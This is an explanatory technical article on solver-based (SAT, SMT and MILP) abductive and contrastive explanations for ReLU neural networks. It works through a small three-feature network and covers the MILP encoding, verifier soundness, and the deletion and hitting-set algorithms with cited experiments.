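# Solver-based explanations and counterfactuals for neural networks

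## How a solver can reason about a neural network

Solver-based explanation uses proof to explain a single decision of a trained machine-learning model. Researchers write the model as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and give them to a solver, a program that determines whether all the constraints can hold at once and, if so, finds values that satisfy them. With the right extra constraints, the solver can prove that a few of the input's values settle the decision, whatever the other values are. It can also find a second input that leads to a different decision. The field is called formal or logic-based explainability, and researchers have applied it to decision trees, random forests, Bayesian classifiers and neural networks. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) names complex neural networks as a key remaining challenge.

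### The classifier and a small example

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed number of classes. An input consists of features, such as the age and income of a loan applicant or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each feature has its own range of values. An instance is a particular input whose classification someone wants to understand.

A neural network computes the class in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a non-linear function. In the networks treated here, that function is nearly always the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, a) for an input a, so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become 0. Without a non-linear function, each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many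 layers there were.

The approach depends on the weights being constants, as they are after training. If the weights were unknown, the constraints would contain products of unknowns (weight times unit output) and would no longer be linear.

The example used from here on has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU. It computes a score

s = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x3 − 0.5

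and answers class 1 if s is above 0, otherwise class 0. The instance is (1, 0, 0). Its ReLU receives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and returns 0, so the score is −0.5 and the class is 0. Nobody needs a solver to understand this network. A large x3 can lift the score above zero without help, whereas x1 and x2 can do it only jointly, when they add up to more than 1.5. The example is useful because every step below can be done by hand, and the same steps apply to a network that nobody could read off the page.

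### SAT, SMT and MILP

Three families of solver matter here. The oldest deals with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. For example, "(p or q) and not p" is true when p is false and q is true. If we add "and not q", no assignment works, and the solver will report that. The number of assignments doubles with each variable, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time on every SAT problem. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) complains that people too often assume this worst case describes practice, where SAT solvers have improved enormously over two decades.

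Networks compute with real numbers, which plain SAT does not handle directly. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, adds them. In an SMT problem, the basic statements can be inequalities such as "x1 ≥ 0.5", combined with "and", "or" and "not" as before. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the usual solver, in which a SAT search picks which basic statements to make true and a separate theory solver checks whether the chosen inequalities are compatible. If they conflict, the theory solver returns a reason, which the search adds to the formula to avoid repeating the mistake. For example, a formula might require both "x1 ≥ 0.5 or x3 ≥ 0.5" and "x1 + x3 ≤ 0.4", where neither variable can be negative. The search tries x1 ≥ 0.5 and then x3 ≥ 0.5. The theory solver rejects each because it would make the sum at least 0.5, so the problem is unsatisfiable.

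Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, comes from operations research. A MILP solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, called the objective, under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The solver typically starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 comes out as 0.5, the solver splits the problem into two copies, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each. To check satisfiability with a MILP solver, one gives it any objective and checks whether it finds a solution.

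Either SMT or MILP can encode a ReLU network, because each ReLU follows one of two linear rules, where the output equals either the input or zero. SMT can express this choice as an "or", while MILP must represent it with a variable restricted to 0 and 1.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

The encoding that most of the explanation literature uses comes from Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, who acknowledge that a similar model had appeared independently. Write a for the number that enters the ReLU and split it into a positive part h and a negative part t:

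h − t = a, with h ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0.

If a is 0.3, then h = 0.3 and t = 0 satisfy this, and h is the correct output. If a is −0.3, then h = 0 and t = 0.3 do the same. But h = 1 and t = 0.7 also satisfy the first case, as does any pair made by adding the same amount to both values. In the running example, the ReLU receives 0 at the instance, so a solver could pick h = t = 0.6, get a score of 0.1, and report class 1 for an input that the network puts in class 0.

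What is missing is the requirement that h or t be zero. Fischetti and Jo add a binary variable z for each ReLU, with two rules:

- z = 1 forces h = 0
- z = 0 forces t = 0

So z indicates which of the two linear rules applies. When a is 0, as it is for the instance (1, 0, 0), both h and t are 0 and z can take either value.

Modern MILP solvers accept "if z = 1 then …" rules directly. Internally, they may convert these rules into ordinary inequalities, h ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and t ≤ M⁻z, where M⁺ and M⁻ are large enough that a always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. In the running example, a lies between −1 and 1, so both M⁺ and M⁻ can be 1. Larger values would also be correct, but loose bounds make the problem much harder to solve.

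Here is the complete network as constraints.

| Constraint | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1 | the range of each feature |
| h − t = x1 + x2 − 1 | the ReLU's input, split in two |
| h ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 | both parts are non-negative |
| z is 0 or 1 | which linear rule applies |
| z = 1 forces h = 0 | the ReLU is off |
| z = 0 forces t = 0 | the ReLU passes its input on |
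| s = h + x3 − 0.5 | the score |

The values of x1, x2 and x3 determine everything else in the table, except z in the tie just mentioned. Fischetti and Jo observe that the constraints therefore can never contradict one another by themselves, since running the network on any input within range produces a solution. If a solver reports a contradiction, it must come from something the user added.

To encode a larger network, repeat the middle rows of the table for every ReLU and use the h of each layer as an input to the next. Max-pooling, which image networks use to take the largest of several values, has a similar encoding. The softmax function, which many classifiers apply at the end to turn scores into probabilities, can be left out because it never changes which score is largest. Larger networks are harder to solve because they have more binary variables. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to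 2²⁰ (about a million) on-off patterns, and much of the work in designing these solvers goes into not having to check them all.

SMT solvers can also treat the ReLU as a primitive. *Reluplex* (2017) does this by extending the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily and corrects them as it proceeds. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if necessary, and can often avoid doing so.

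### The query

Everything in the later sections rests on asking a solver whether three kinds of constraints can all be true together. The first kind describes the network. The second defines the perturbation region, the set of inputs over which somebody wants a guarantee. The third is the opposite of the decision.

Adding the negation of a statement to the constraints is the standard way to turn a proof into a search. The statement follows from the constraints exactly when no solution satisfies both the constraints and the negation. For the instance (1, 0, 0), the decision is class 0, which means s ≤ 0, so the negation is s > 0.

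Suppose we want to know whether x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 suffice for class 0. Then x2 and x3 are the fixed features, which keep the instance's values, and x1 can take any value from 0 to 1. The solver receives the table above, along with x2 = 0, x3 = 0 and s > 0. It has two cases to check.

- If z = 1, then h = 0 and s = 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which contradicts s > 0.
- If z = 0, then t = 0 and h = x1 − 1. That is at most 0, and h may not be negative, so h = 0 and again s = −0.5.

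Neither case has a solution, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the network outputs class 0 for every value of x1 in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

If we instead fix x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 and let x2 vary, the solver returns "satisfiable" with a solution, for example x2 = 1, h = 1, t = 0, z = 0 and s = 0.5. The network puts this input, (1, 1, 0), in class 1, which shows that x1 and x3 do not suffice.

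Instead of fixing some features and freeing the rest, a solver can let every feature move by at most 0.2 from the instance and check whether the decision stays the same. It does, because h and x3 can each reach at most 0.2, which leaves the score s at −0.1 or lower. With a margin of 0.3, the solver would find (1, 0.3, 0.3), where s is 0.1.

MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as s > 0, so a user can maximize s and check whether the result exceeds 0. With more than two classes, the negated decision becomes an "or" condition, since it holds if any other class scores at least as high as this one. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) encodes this condition by adding one binary variable per rival class and requiring at least one of these variables to equal 1. A tie then counts as a failure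 of the decision, which is the conservative choice.

### Sound, complete, and out of time

A verifier is a program that answers such queries about networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions for a verifier that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". Such a verifier is sound if it returns "true" only for claims that are true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true claim.

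Neither soundness nor completeness is enough on its own. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but never answers the question. A program that searches for counterexamples at random and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it cannot find a counterexample where none exists. But it is wrong whenever it misses one that does exist. An exact encoding with a correct solver is both sound and complete, though *When to Trust AI* (2023) notes that it takes exponential time in the worst case.

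Many verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. They replace the network with a simpler approximation that allows every output the network can produce, and perhaps others. If the approximation cannot produce the wrong class, neither can the network, but if the approximation can, the result is inconclusive.

The running example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose x2 = 0, x1 varies over its whole range, and x3 can go up to 0.1. The true score never exceeds −0.4. If we drop the requirement that z be 0 or 1 but keep the inequalities h ≤ 1 − z and t ≤ z, the constraints allow a false solution at x1 = 1 and x3 = 0.1, with z, h and t all equal to 0.5 and a score of 0.1. No real input produces these values. An incomplete verifier would stop here and report "unknown", while a MILP solver would split on z, find no solution in either half, and report "unsatisfiable". Tighter bounds can rule out the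 false solution with less computation. In this region x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so M⁺ can shrink from 1 to 0. The inequality for h then becomes h ≤ 0, which removes the false solution without any splitting.

Most leading tools now combine the two approaches. They start with bounds that are quick to compute, then split where those bounds are too weak. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entrants have converged on this design and run it on graphics processors.

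A complete solver is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. In practice users set a time limit, and a solver that reaches it has proved neither that the property holds nor that it fails. The competition's scoring reflects this by giving no points for a timeout, while a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. If a query times out while the solver is computing an explanation, the safe choice is to keep the feature being tested. The explanation's guarantee still holds, but it may include more features than necessary.

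A "satisfiable" answer is easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. An "unsatisfiable" answer usually comes without evidence, so one has to trust the solver. The organisers therefore settle disagreements between tools by requiring a valid counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. Even this check is not fully reliable, since rounding sometimes made the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware.

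One entrant in 2025, SobolBox, searches by sampling, and its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as high-confidence but unsound. It had 55 wrong or unsupported results by the strict check, and 437 when the organisers accepted counterexamples to within a tolerance of one millionth. Tools that are claimed to be sound had such results too; NeuralSAT, which finished second, had 5 by the strict check. Kaulen and colleagues list a longer-term goal of requiring solvers to supply a checkable proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. Szász and colleagues show that even a correct proof about exact arithmetic may not cover the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network.

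### Where the method came from

Logicians call this kind of reasoning abduction, which means going from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Formally, given a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation, an explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. In the running example, the theory is the table of constraints, the hypotheses are "x1 = 1", "x2 = 0" and "x3 = 0", and the observation is "class 0". Any subset of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory because the instance satisfies all three. Work on explanation in AI goes back to the 1970s, and the link with abduction was well established long before anyone applied it to trained classifiers.

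Two papers took that step in 2018. One of them, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), deals with classifiers that compute a probability and output yes if it is above some threshold. It compiles each classifier into a decision diagram, a chart that tests one feature after another and ends in the same yes or no as the original on every input. The diagram can then be used to find minimal sets of feature values that make all other features irrelevant, which the paper calls prime-implicant explanations. In its invented admissions example, an applicant with all four features favourable has three such explanations, and the shortest consists of work experience and a good grade average. The drawback is that compilation is NP-hard even for the simplest Bayesian classifiers, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

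*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva), posted later in 2018 and published in 2019, does without the compilation. Its method needs only a model that can be written as constraints and a solver that can answer the query above. The method repeats the query, trying to drop one feature at a time. Ignatiev et al. adopted Fischetti and Jo's encoding and tested it with SMT and MILP solvers on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. MILP was generally faster. The two papers' definitions are equivalent, as Marques-Silva notes, and "abductive explanation" has since become the more common name.

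The most widely used explanation methods work differently. LIME samples inputs near the instance, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients are used as the importance of each feature. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each feature by a weighted average of how much the model's expected output changes when that feature is added to those already fixed at the instance's values. Saliency maps, common for images, use gradients to measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. All three are attribution methods, meaning they give every feature a number. Anchors is closer to the solver-based approach because it returns a set of features, but it only requires that the decision be very likely to stay the same when the other features vary according to some distribution. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor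 as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations, which require a probability of exactly 1. If x3 is fixed at 0 in the running network and x1 and x2 are drawn uniformly at random, the class stays 0 in 87.5% of cases, so "x3 = 0" would pass as an anchor with a threshold of 85%. A solver rejects it and returns a counterexample such as (1, 1, 0). Whether the other 12.5% of cases matter depends on what the explanation is for. Sampling has the considerable advantage that it doesn't need access to the model's weights and works on networks far too large for any exact solver.

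## Feature sets that guarantee a decision

The solver query showed that x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 are enough to guarantee the decision of the network in the running example for the instance (1, 0, 0). An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee a decision, such that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

### The definition

Number the features 1 to m, and write v₁, …, vₘ for the instance's values and c for its class. A set X of features is sufficient for the decision if the following holds for every input x in the perturbation region:

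if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then the network puts x in class c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. Many papers use "weak abductive explanation" for a sufficient set that may contain superfluous features. In this section, the perturbation region is the whole feature space, so a free feature can take any value in its range. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives this definition for neural networks, with a lower and an upper bound for each input.

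Three features have only eight subsets, so we can check them all for the instance (1, 0, 0).

| Fixed features | Sufficient for class 0? | Input in class 1 that agrees on the fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | (1, 1, 1) |
| x1 | no | (1, 0, 1) |
| x2 | no | (1, 0, 1) |
| x3 | no | (1, 1, 0) |
| x1, x2 | no | (1, 0, 1) |
| x1, x3 | no | (1, 1, 0) |
| x2, x3 | yes | |
| x1, x2, x3 | yes | |

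The full set is sufficient but not minimal, so {x2, x3} is the only abductive explanation. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) get the same answer in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* for a Boolean version of this classifier, where the class is 1 if x1 and x2 are both true or x3 is true. The explanation leaves out x1, the only nonzero feature, because a high x1 can only help to produce class 1.

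### Prime implicants and abduction

A conjunction of facts that implies a statement is an implicant of that statement. It is a prime implicant if removing any of the facts breaks the implication. An abductive explanation is a prime implicant in this sense. Let C be the facts "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0", F the constraints that describe the network, and E the decision. Sufficiency means that C and F together imply E. As Ignatiev and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to C alone implying "if F then E". A minimal C is therefore a prime implicant of "if F then E".

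However, a prime implicant may not explain the instance. In the running network, "x1 = 0 and x3 = 0" is a prime implicant for class 0, because together the two conditions ensure that the ReLU receives at most 0, and neither is enough by itself. This prime implicant explains (0, 1, 0) but not (1, 0, 0), where x1 is 1. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier, whereas an abductive explanation must also be true of the instance.

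The connection with abduction is looser than the name suggests. Ordinary abduction produces guesses. Someone who sees wet grass and infers rain may be wrong, because a sprinkler may have wet it. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives this risk of error as the reason for preferring minimal explanations, which assume the least. With a classifier, the hypotheses are the instance's own feature values, which are known. An extra feature value can't make the explanation false, but it does make it narrower. "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0" covers every input with those two values. Adding "x1 = 1" restricts the guarantee to one input, whose class the user already knew.

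The problem of choosing among explanations does carry over. *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (2014) describes the existence of several explanations, not all equally compelling, as a general characteristic of abductive reasoning. People usually prefer simple explanations, in one of two common senses. An explanation is minimal if it has no superfluous part, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer parts.

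### Dropping one feature at a time

Listing all subsets is infeasible for an image with 784 pixels, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. The deletion algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues needs only one solver query per feature. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order, freeing each one and using the solver to check whether the class can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free for good.

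Here is the whole run on the running network, in the order x1, x2, x3.

| Feature tested | Still fixed | Solver's answer to "can s exceed 0?" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | unsatisfiable | x1 stays free |
| x2 | x3 = 0 | satisfiable, e.g. (1, 1, 0) with s = 0.5 | fix x2 again |
| x3 | x2 = 0 | satisfiable, e.g. (1, 0, 1) with s = 0.5 | fix x3 again |

The algorithm returns {x2, x3}. It never goes back to a feature it has kept, even though later deletions change the set around that feature. One pass is enough because any superset of a sufficient set is sufficient. Fixing more features only removes inputs from the collection that must all have class c. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls this property monotonicity. Equivalently, any subset of an insufficient set is insufficient.

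The final set is sufficient because the algorithm keeps the set sufficient at every step. It starts with every feature fixed, when the only input that agrees with the instance is the instance itself. It then removes a feature only when the solver has proved that the remaining ones suffice.

The final set W is minimal, meaning that no proper subset of W is sufficient. Let i be any feature in W. When the algorithm tested i, the current set V contained everything in W and perhaps more. The algorithm kept i because the solver found a counterexample, which showed that V without i was insufficient. W without i is a subset of V without i, so it is insufficient too. Every proper subset of W lacks at least one of W's features, so it is contained in one of these insufficient sets and is also insufficient.

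The proof of sufficiency relies only on the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers being correct, while the proof of minimality also relies on its "satisfiable" answers. If the solver times out, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

The deletion algorithm is much older than its use on neural networks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* traces it to work by Valiant and reports that some authors find it implicit in 19th-century writing. The algorithm can trim any set already known to be sufficient, including one that a heuristic method proposes and a single query confirms. Later work has found faster ways to search, but *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* still uses removing attributes one by one as its base procedure.

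### Why the order matters

The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests features. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes two integers, i1 and i2, and outputs 2 if neither is positive and 1 otherwise. For i1 = 3 and i2 = 2, the output is 1, and either value alone guarantees it. If the algorithm tests i1 first, it frees i1 and then has to keep i2, so the explanation is "i2 = 2". If it tests i2 first, the explanation is "i1 = 3".

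Both of those explanations have one feature, so the order affects only which feature appears. In the admissions example of Shih and colleagues, the order also affects how many features the explanation has. The shortest explanation has two features, work experience and the grade average. Two other explanations have three features each. Both include a first application and a passed entrance exam, and the third feature is either work experience or the grade average.

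Suppose the algorithm tests work experience first. The other three features suffice, so the algorithm drops work experience but can then drop none of the others. The resulting three-feature explanation is minimal but not minimum. If the algorithm instead tests the first application and the exam before the rest, it drops both and returns the two-feature explanation.

Any abductive explanation can be found by testing the features outside it for removal before those inside it. Each feature outside can be removed, because the remaining features always contain the explanation. None of the features inside can then be removed, because the explanation is minimal. But nobody knows in advance which order leads to the smallest explanation.

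### Finding a minimum explanation

The second algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues finds a minimum explanation by learning from counterexamples. Suppose an input differs from the instance only in x2 and x3 but has a different class. Then every sufficient set must contain x2 or x3, because the input matches the instance on all the other features and still has a different class.

The algorithm keeps a list of such requirements, each of them a set of features of which at least one must be in the explanation. A set that shares a feature with every entry on the list is a hitting set. In each round the algorithm does the following:

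1. Find a smallest hitting set for the current list.
2. Ask the solver whether fixing these features guarantees the decision.
3. If it does, stop and return the set.
4. If it doesn't, take the solver's counterexample, collect the features on which it differs from the instance, and add them to the list as a new requirement.

The counterexamples depend on the solver. One possible run on the running network goes like this:

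| Round | Smallest hitting set | Counterexample | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | (0, 1, 1) | x1 or x2 or x3 |
| 2 | {x1} | (1, 0, 1) | x3 |
| 3 | {x3} | (1, 1, 0) | x2 |
| 4 | {x2, x3} | none | |

When the algorithm stops, its answer must be a minimum explanation, because every sufficient set meets all the requirements on the list and so can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set. The algorithm must eventually stop because there are finitely many sets and none can come up twice. Each new requirement contains only features outside the set just tested, which rules that set out.

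Deletion takes one query per feature, whereas this algorithm may need exponentially many, and each round also involves finding a smallest hitting set, which is itself a hard problem. The overall task is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above SAT, roughly because it involves deciding whether a small set of features exists such that all inputs agreeing with it have the same class.

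### The first experiments on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms in 2018 on 12 small tabular datasets, with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples each. For each dataset they trained a network with 10, 15 or 20 hidden units and at least 92% accuracy. They tried to explain the network's decision on every sample, allowing 1,800 seconds per dataset on a laptop. The MILP solver was CPLEX, and the SMT solver was Yices2, the best of four they tried. The table gives averages per explanation for seven of the datasets. A dash means the method didn't finish the dataset in time.

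| Dataset | Features | Minimal: size | MILP (s) | SMT (s) | Minimum: size | MILP (s) | SMT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.46 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6.44 | 0.67 | 1.61 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 4.86 | 0.41 | 2.18 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 | – |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 9.39 | 2.89 | 4.07 |
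| australian | 14 | 8.79 | 0.33 | 1.38 | – | – | – |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | 5.08 | – | – | – |

Across all 12 datasets, a minimal explanation contained 60.5% of the features on average. One explanation on the australian data contained only 1 of the 14 features, while most datasets had at least one explanation that contained every feature.

MILP clearly beats SMT on the hard cases: its slowest minimal explanation took 2.75 seconds, while the slowest with SMT took just over a minute. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that MILP is consistently better, which is slightly too strong, since the SMT solver Yices2 was quicker on average on the voting data and, narrowly, on one other dataset.

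On the nine datasets that the MILP version finished, minimum explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for minimal explanations. Computing minimum rather than minimal explanations raised the average time on the cleve data from a third of a second to over five seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage of minimum explanations questionable, which seems right given the small reduction in size.

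Images were much harder. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, the networks had 15 or 20 hidden units and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. MILP took about 53 seconds on average to find one minimal explanation. SMT found none within an hour, and neither solver found a minimum explanation in that time. The minimal explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500.

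These networks were tiny even for 2018, and the experiments are best read as a starting point. *FAME* (2026) reports explanations for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on small colour photographs. It computes them from an approximation of the network because exact methods are intractable for a network that large.

Shih and colleagues explained why a Bayesian classifier labelled a particular member of Congress a Republican from 16 votes, and the shortest explanation had nine votes. In the 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and got explanations of three to five votes for the same person. Both methods are exact, so the difference lies in the classifiers. Ignatiev and colleagues call the result impressive and suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but a network that ignores most of the votes will have short explanations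 whether or not it is right to ignore them.

### What a person learns from a sufficient set

An abductive explanation is a rule about the network that holds without exception, such as "if x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the class is 0", so a person can apply it to inputs other than the one it explains. If two facts about a loan applicant guarantee refusal, the model refuses every applicant with those two facts, and anyone who considers that unreasonable can conclude that the model is flawed.

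Such a rule can be informative even for a model that people consider readable. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* gives a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which the path to one decision has five tests. Two of those tests are enough to guarantee the decision, and the solver's explanation contains only those two, whereas someone reading the tree would naturally cite all five.

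The rule also provides different information from an attribution score. Marques-Silva gives an example of a tree with three features and a numeric output, where x1 = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1/2. For the input (1, 1, 2), the exact SHAP score of x1 is 0, while the scores of x2 and x3, which don't affect the output when x1 is 1, are −0.0625 and −0.25. The score of x1 is 0 because fixing x1 lowers the average output when x3 is free and raises it when x3 is fixed, and these effects cancel. Marques-Silva regards such scores as misleading. They are correct as statements about averages, but a score of 0 does not mean that x1 played no part in the output.

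A sufficient set doesn't show how the network combines the features, or whether each one raises or lowers the score. A feature outside the set can still be important to the network. In the running example, x1 is outside the set but matters a great deal when x2 is 1.

The rule can also be narrower than necessary. With real-valued features, "x2 = 0" excludes an input with x2 = 0.001. Marques-Silva describes inflated explanations, which replace single values with sets of values and are the subject of *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023). In the running network, "x2 ≤ 0.3 and x3 ≤ 0.2" still guarantees class 0, because the ReLU then contributes at most 0.3 and the score can't exceed 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. These ranges aren't the only option either, since "x2 ≤ 0.1 and x3 ≤ 0.4" would work equally well.

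### Why background pixels appear

The MNIST explanations include large areas of empty background, although people seeing them for the first time tend to expect the pixels of the pen stroke. For a network that separates 1 from 3, Ignatiev and colleagues explain that the shape of a 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3. If the explanation fixed only the stroke of a 1, the solver could fill in the rest of a 3 around it, so the explanation also has to fix enough background pixels at black to prevent this. Similarly, the explanation in the running example consists entirely of zeros.

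Some of the background pixels are in the explanation because the absence of ink is part of what makes the image a 1. The rest are needed because free pixels can take any values in any combination, so the explanation must also guarantee the decision for images that look like static and that no pen could produce. Marques-Silva acknowledges the criticism that many points in the feature space are unrealistic, and mentions work that infers constraints on the inputs and computes explanations under them. Another remedy is to limit how much each pixel's value may change.

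An explanation with 500 pixels is hard to take in, even when every pixel has a justification. Marques-Silva concedes that explanations can be significantly larger than a human decision-maker can understand. One response is to accept a small probability that the decision changes, which allows smaller sets but gives up the strict guarantee.

### One explanation among many

Ignatiev and colleagues first tested the pixels of digit images from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the explanations ended up in the lower part of the image. This was due to the testing order rather than the network, because the algorithm reached the lower pixels last, when it could remove few more without losing the guarantee. They note that the result is logically correct but may give some users no reasonable hint about why the image has its class.

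A serious objection is that the answer is arbitrary if a decision has many minimal explanations and the program picks one based on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. Shih and colleagues counted 30 explanations for the one member of Congress above. Whoever chooses the explanation can also pick a convenient one. In the admissions example, no feature appears in all three explanations, so the university can leave out any one feature it would prefer not to mention and still give a valid explanation.

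*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* replies that the differing explanations are all valid abductive explanations. That is true, and it distinguishes them from heuristic explanations, which can disagree because some are wrong. But it doesn't help the applicant, who receives one explanation and can't know what the others contain.

Ignatiev and colleagues suggest enumerating several explanations. This works well when there are three and tolerably when there are 30, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) construct a case where the classifier copies its last feature, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 features all equal to 1, the obvious explanation is the last feature, but each of the 184,756 sets of ten other features is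 also an explanation.

They compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies, and discard an explanation if another one covers everything it covers and more. Suppose a classifier outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is pregnant" and "is a woman" are both minimal explanations. The second covers more people, so only it is kept. In the 21-feature case, only the last feature is kept.

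The remedy works only when there are constraints between the features. Without them, two different minimal explanations each cover some inputs that the other doesn't. In the two-integer example, "i1 = 3" covers (3, −1) and "i2 = 2" covers (−1, 2), so coverage gives no reason to prefer either.

Another approach summarises all the explanations in one score per feature. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution, in which a feature has a positive score if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and zero otherwise. A natural score is the share of explanations that contain the feature. This avoids having to choose one explanation, but it loses information. In the admissions example, each of the four features appears in two of the three explanations, so they all get the same score, and the scores don't show that work experience and the grade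 average suffice without the other two. Computing the scores also requires enumerating the explanations, or at least estimating what enumeration would find.

The user can also choose the order deliberately. Ignatiev and colleagues tried testing the pixels farthest from the centre first, reasoning that the important part of an image is usually near the middle, and also tried testing dark pixels before light ones. Both orders changed which pixels remained but preserved the guarantee. Ignatiev and colleagues also propose weighting features to express preferences. Choosing deliberately replaces an arbitrary result with a decision that people can defend or criticise. This is a sensible solution if the user makes the decision, but it is weak if the organisation under scrutiny does.

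Whether a feature is necessary or relevant doesn't depend on the order. A feature is necessary if it appears in every abductive explanation, and relevant if it appears in at least one. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies both. Checking necessity takes one query per feature, which tests whether the class can change when only that feature varies. If the class can change, every sufficient set must include the feature; otherwise the other features are sufficient, and some explanation omits it. In the running network, x2 and x3 are necessary and x1 is irrelevant, so there is only one explanation. The admitted student has no necessary features, because changing any one of the four alone would still have left the student with a place.

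## Feature sets that can change a decision

An abductive explanation shows why a model refused a loan, but the applicant may care more about what could have led to approval. A contrastive explanation identifies a minimal set of features that could have changed the decision if their values had been different.

### The definition

As before, v₁, …, vₘ are the instance's values and c is its class. A set Y of features can change the decision if the perturbation region contains at least one input x for which both of these hold:

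- xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y
- the network puts x in a class other than c

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the decision, where no proper subset of it can. A weak contrastive explanation can also change the decision but may contain unnecessary features. The perturbation region is still the whole feature space, except in the discussion of adversarial examples below.

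| | Abductive explanation X | Contrastive explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Features that keep the instance's values | those in X | those outside Y |
| Claim about the inputs that agree on them | all have class c | at least one has another class |
| Solver's answer that proves the claim | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |

A set can change the decision exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient, so we can read the contrastive explanations of the instance (1, 0, 0) from the earlier table of eight subsets. With x1 and x3 fixed, the solver found (1, 1, 0) in class 1, so {x2} can change the decision. With x1 and x2 fixed, it found (1, 0, 1) in class 1, so {x3} can too. {x1} can't, because x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 guarantee class 0. Every larger set contains x2 or x3 and so isn't minimal. The only contrastive explanations are therefore {x2} and {x3}.

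Running the deletion algorithm in reverse finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free, tries fixing each one in turn, and leaves it fixed if the class can still change. In the order x1, x2, x3, it fixes x1 and x2 and returns {x3}, while the order x1, x3, x2 returns {x2}.

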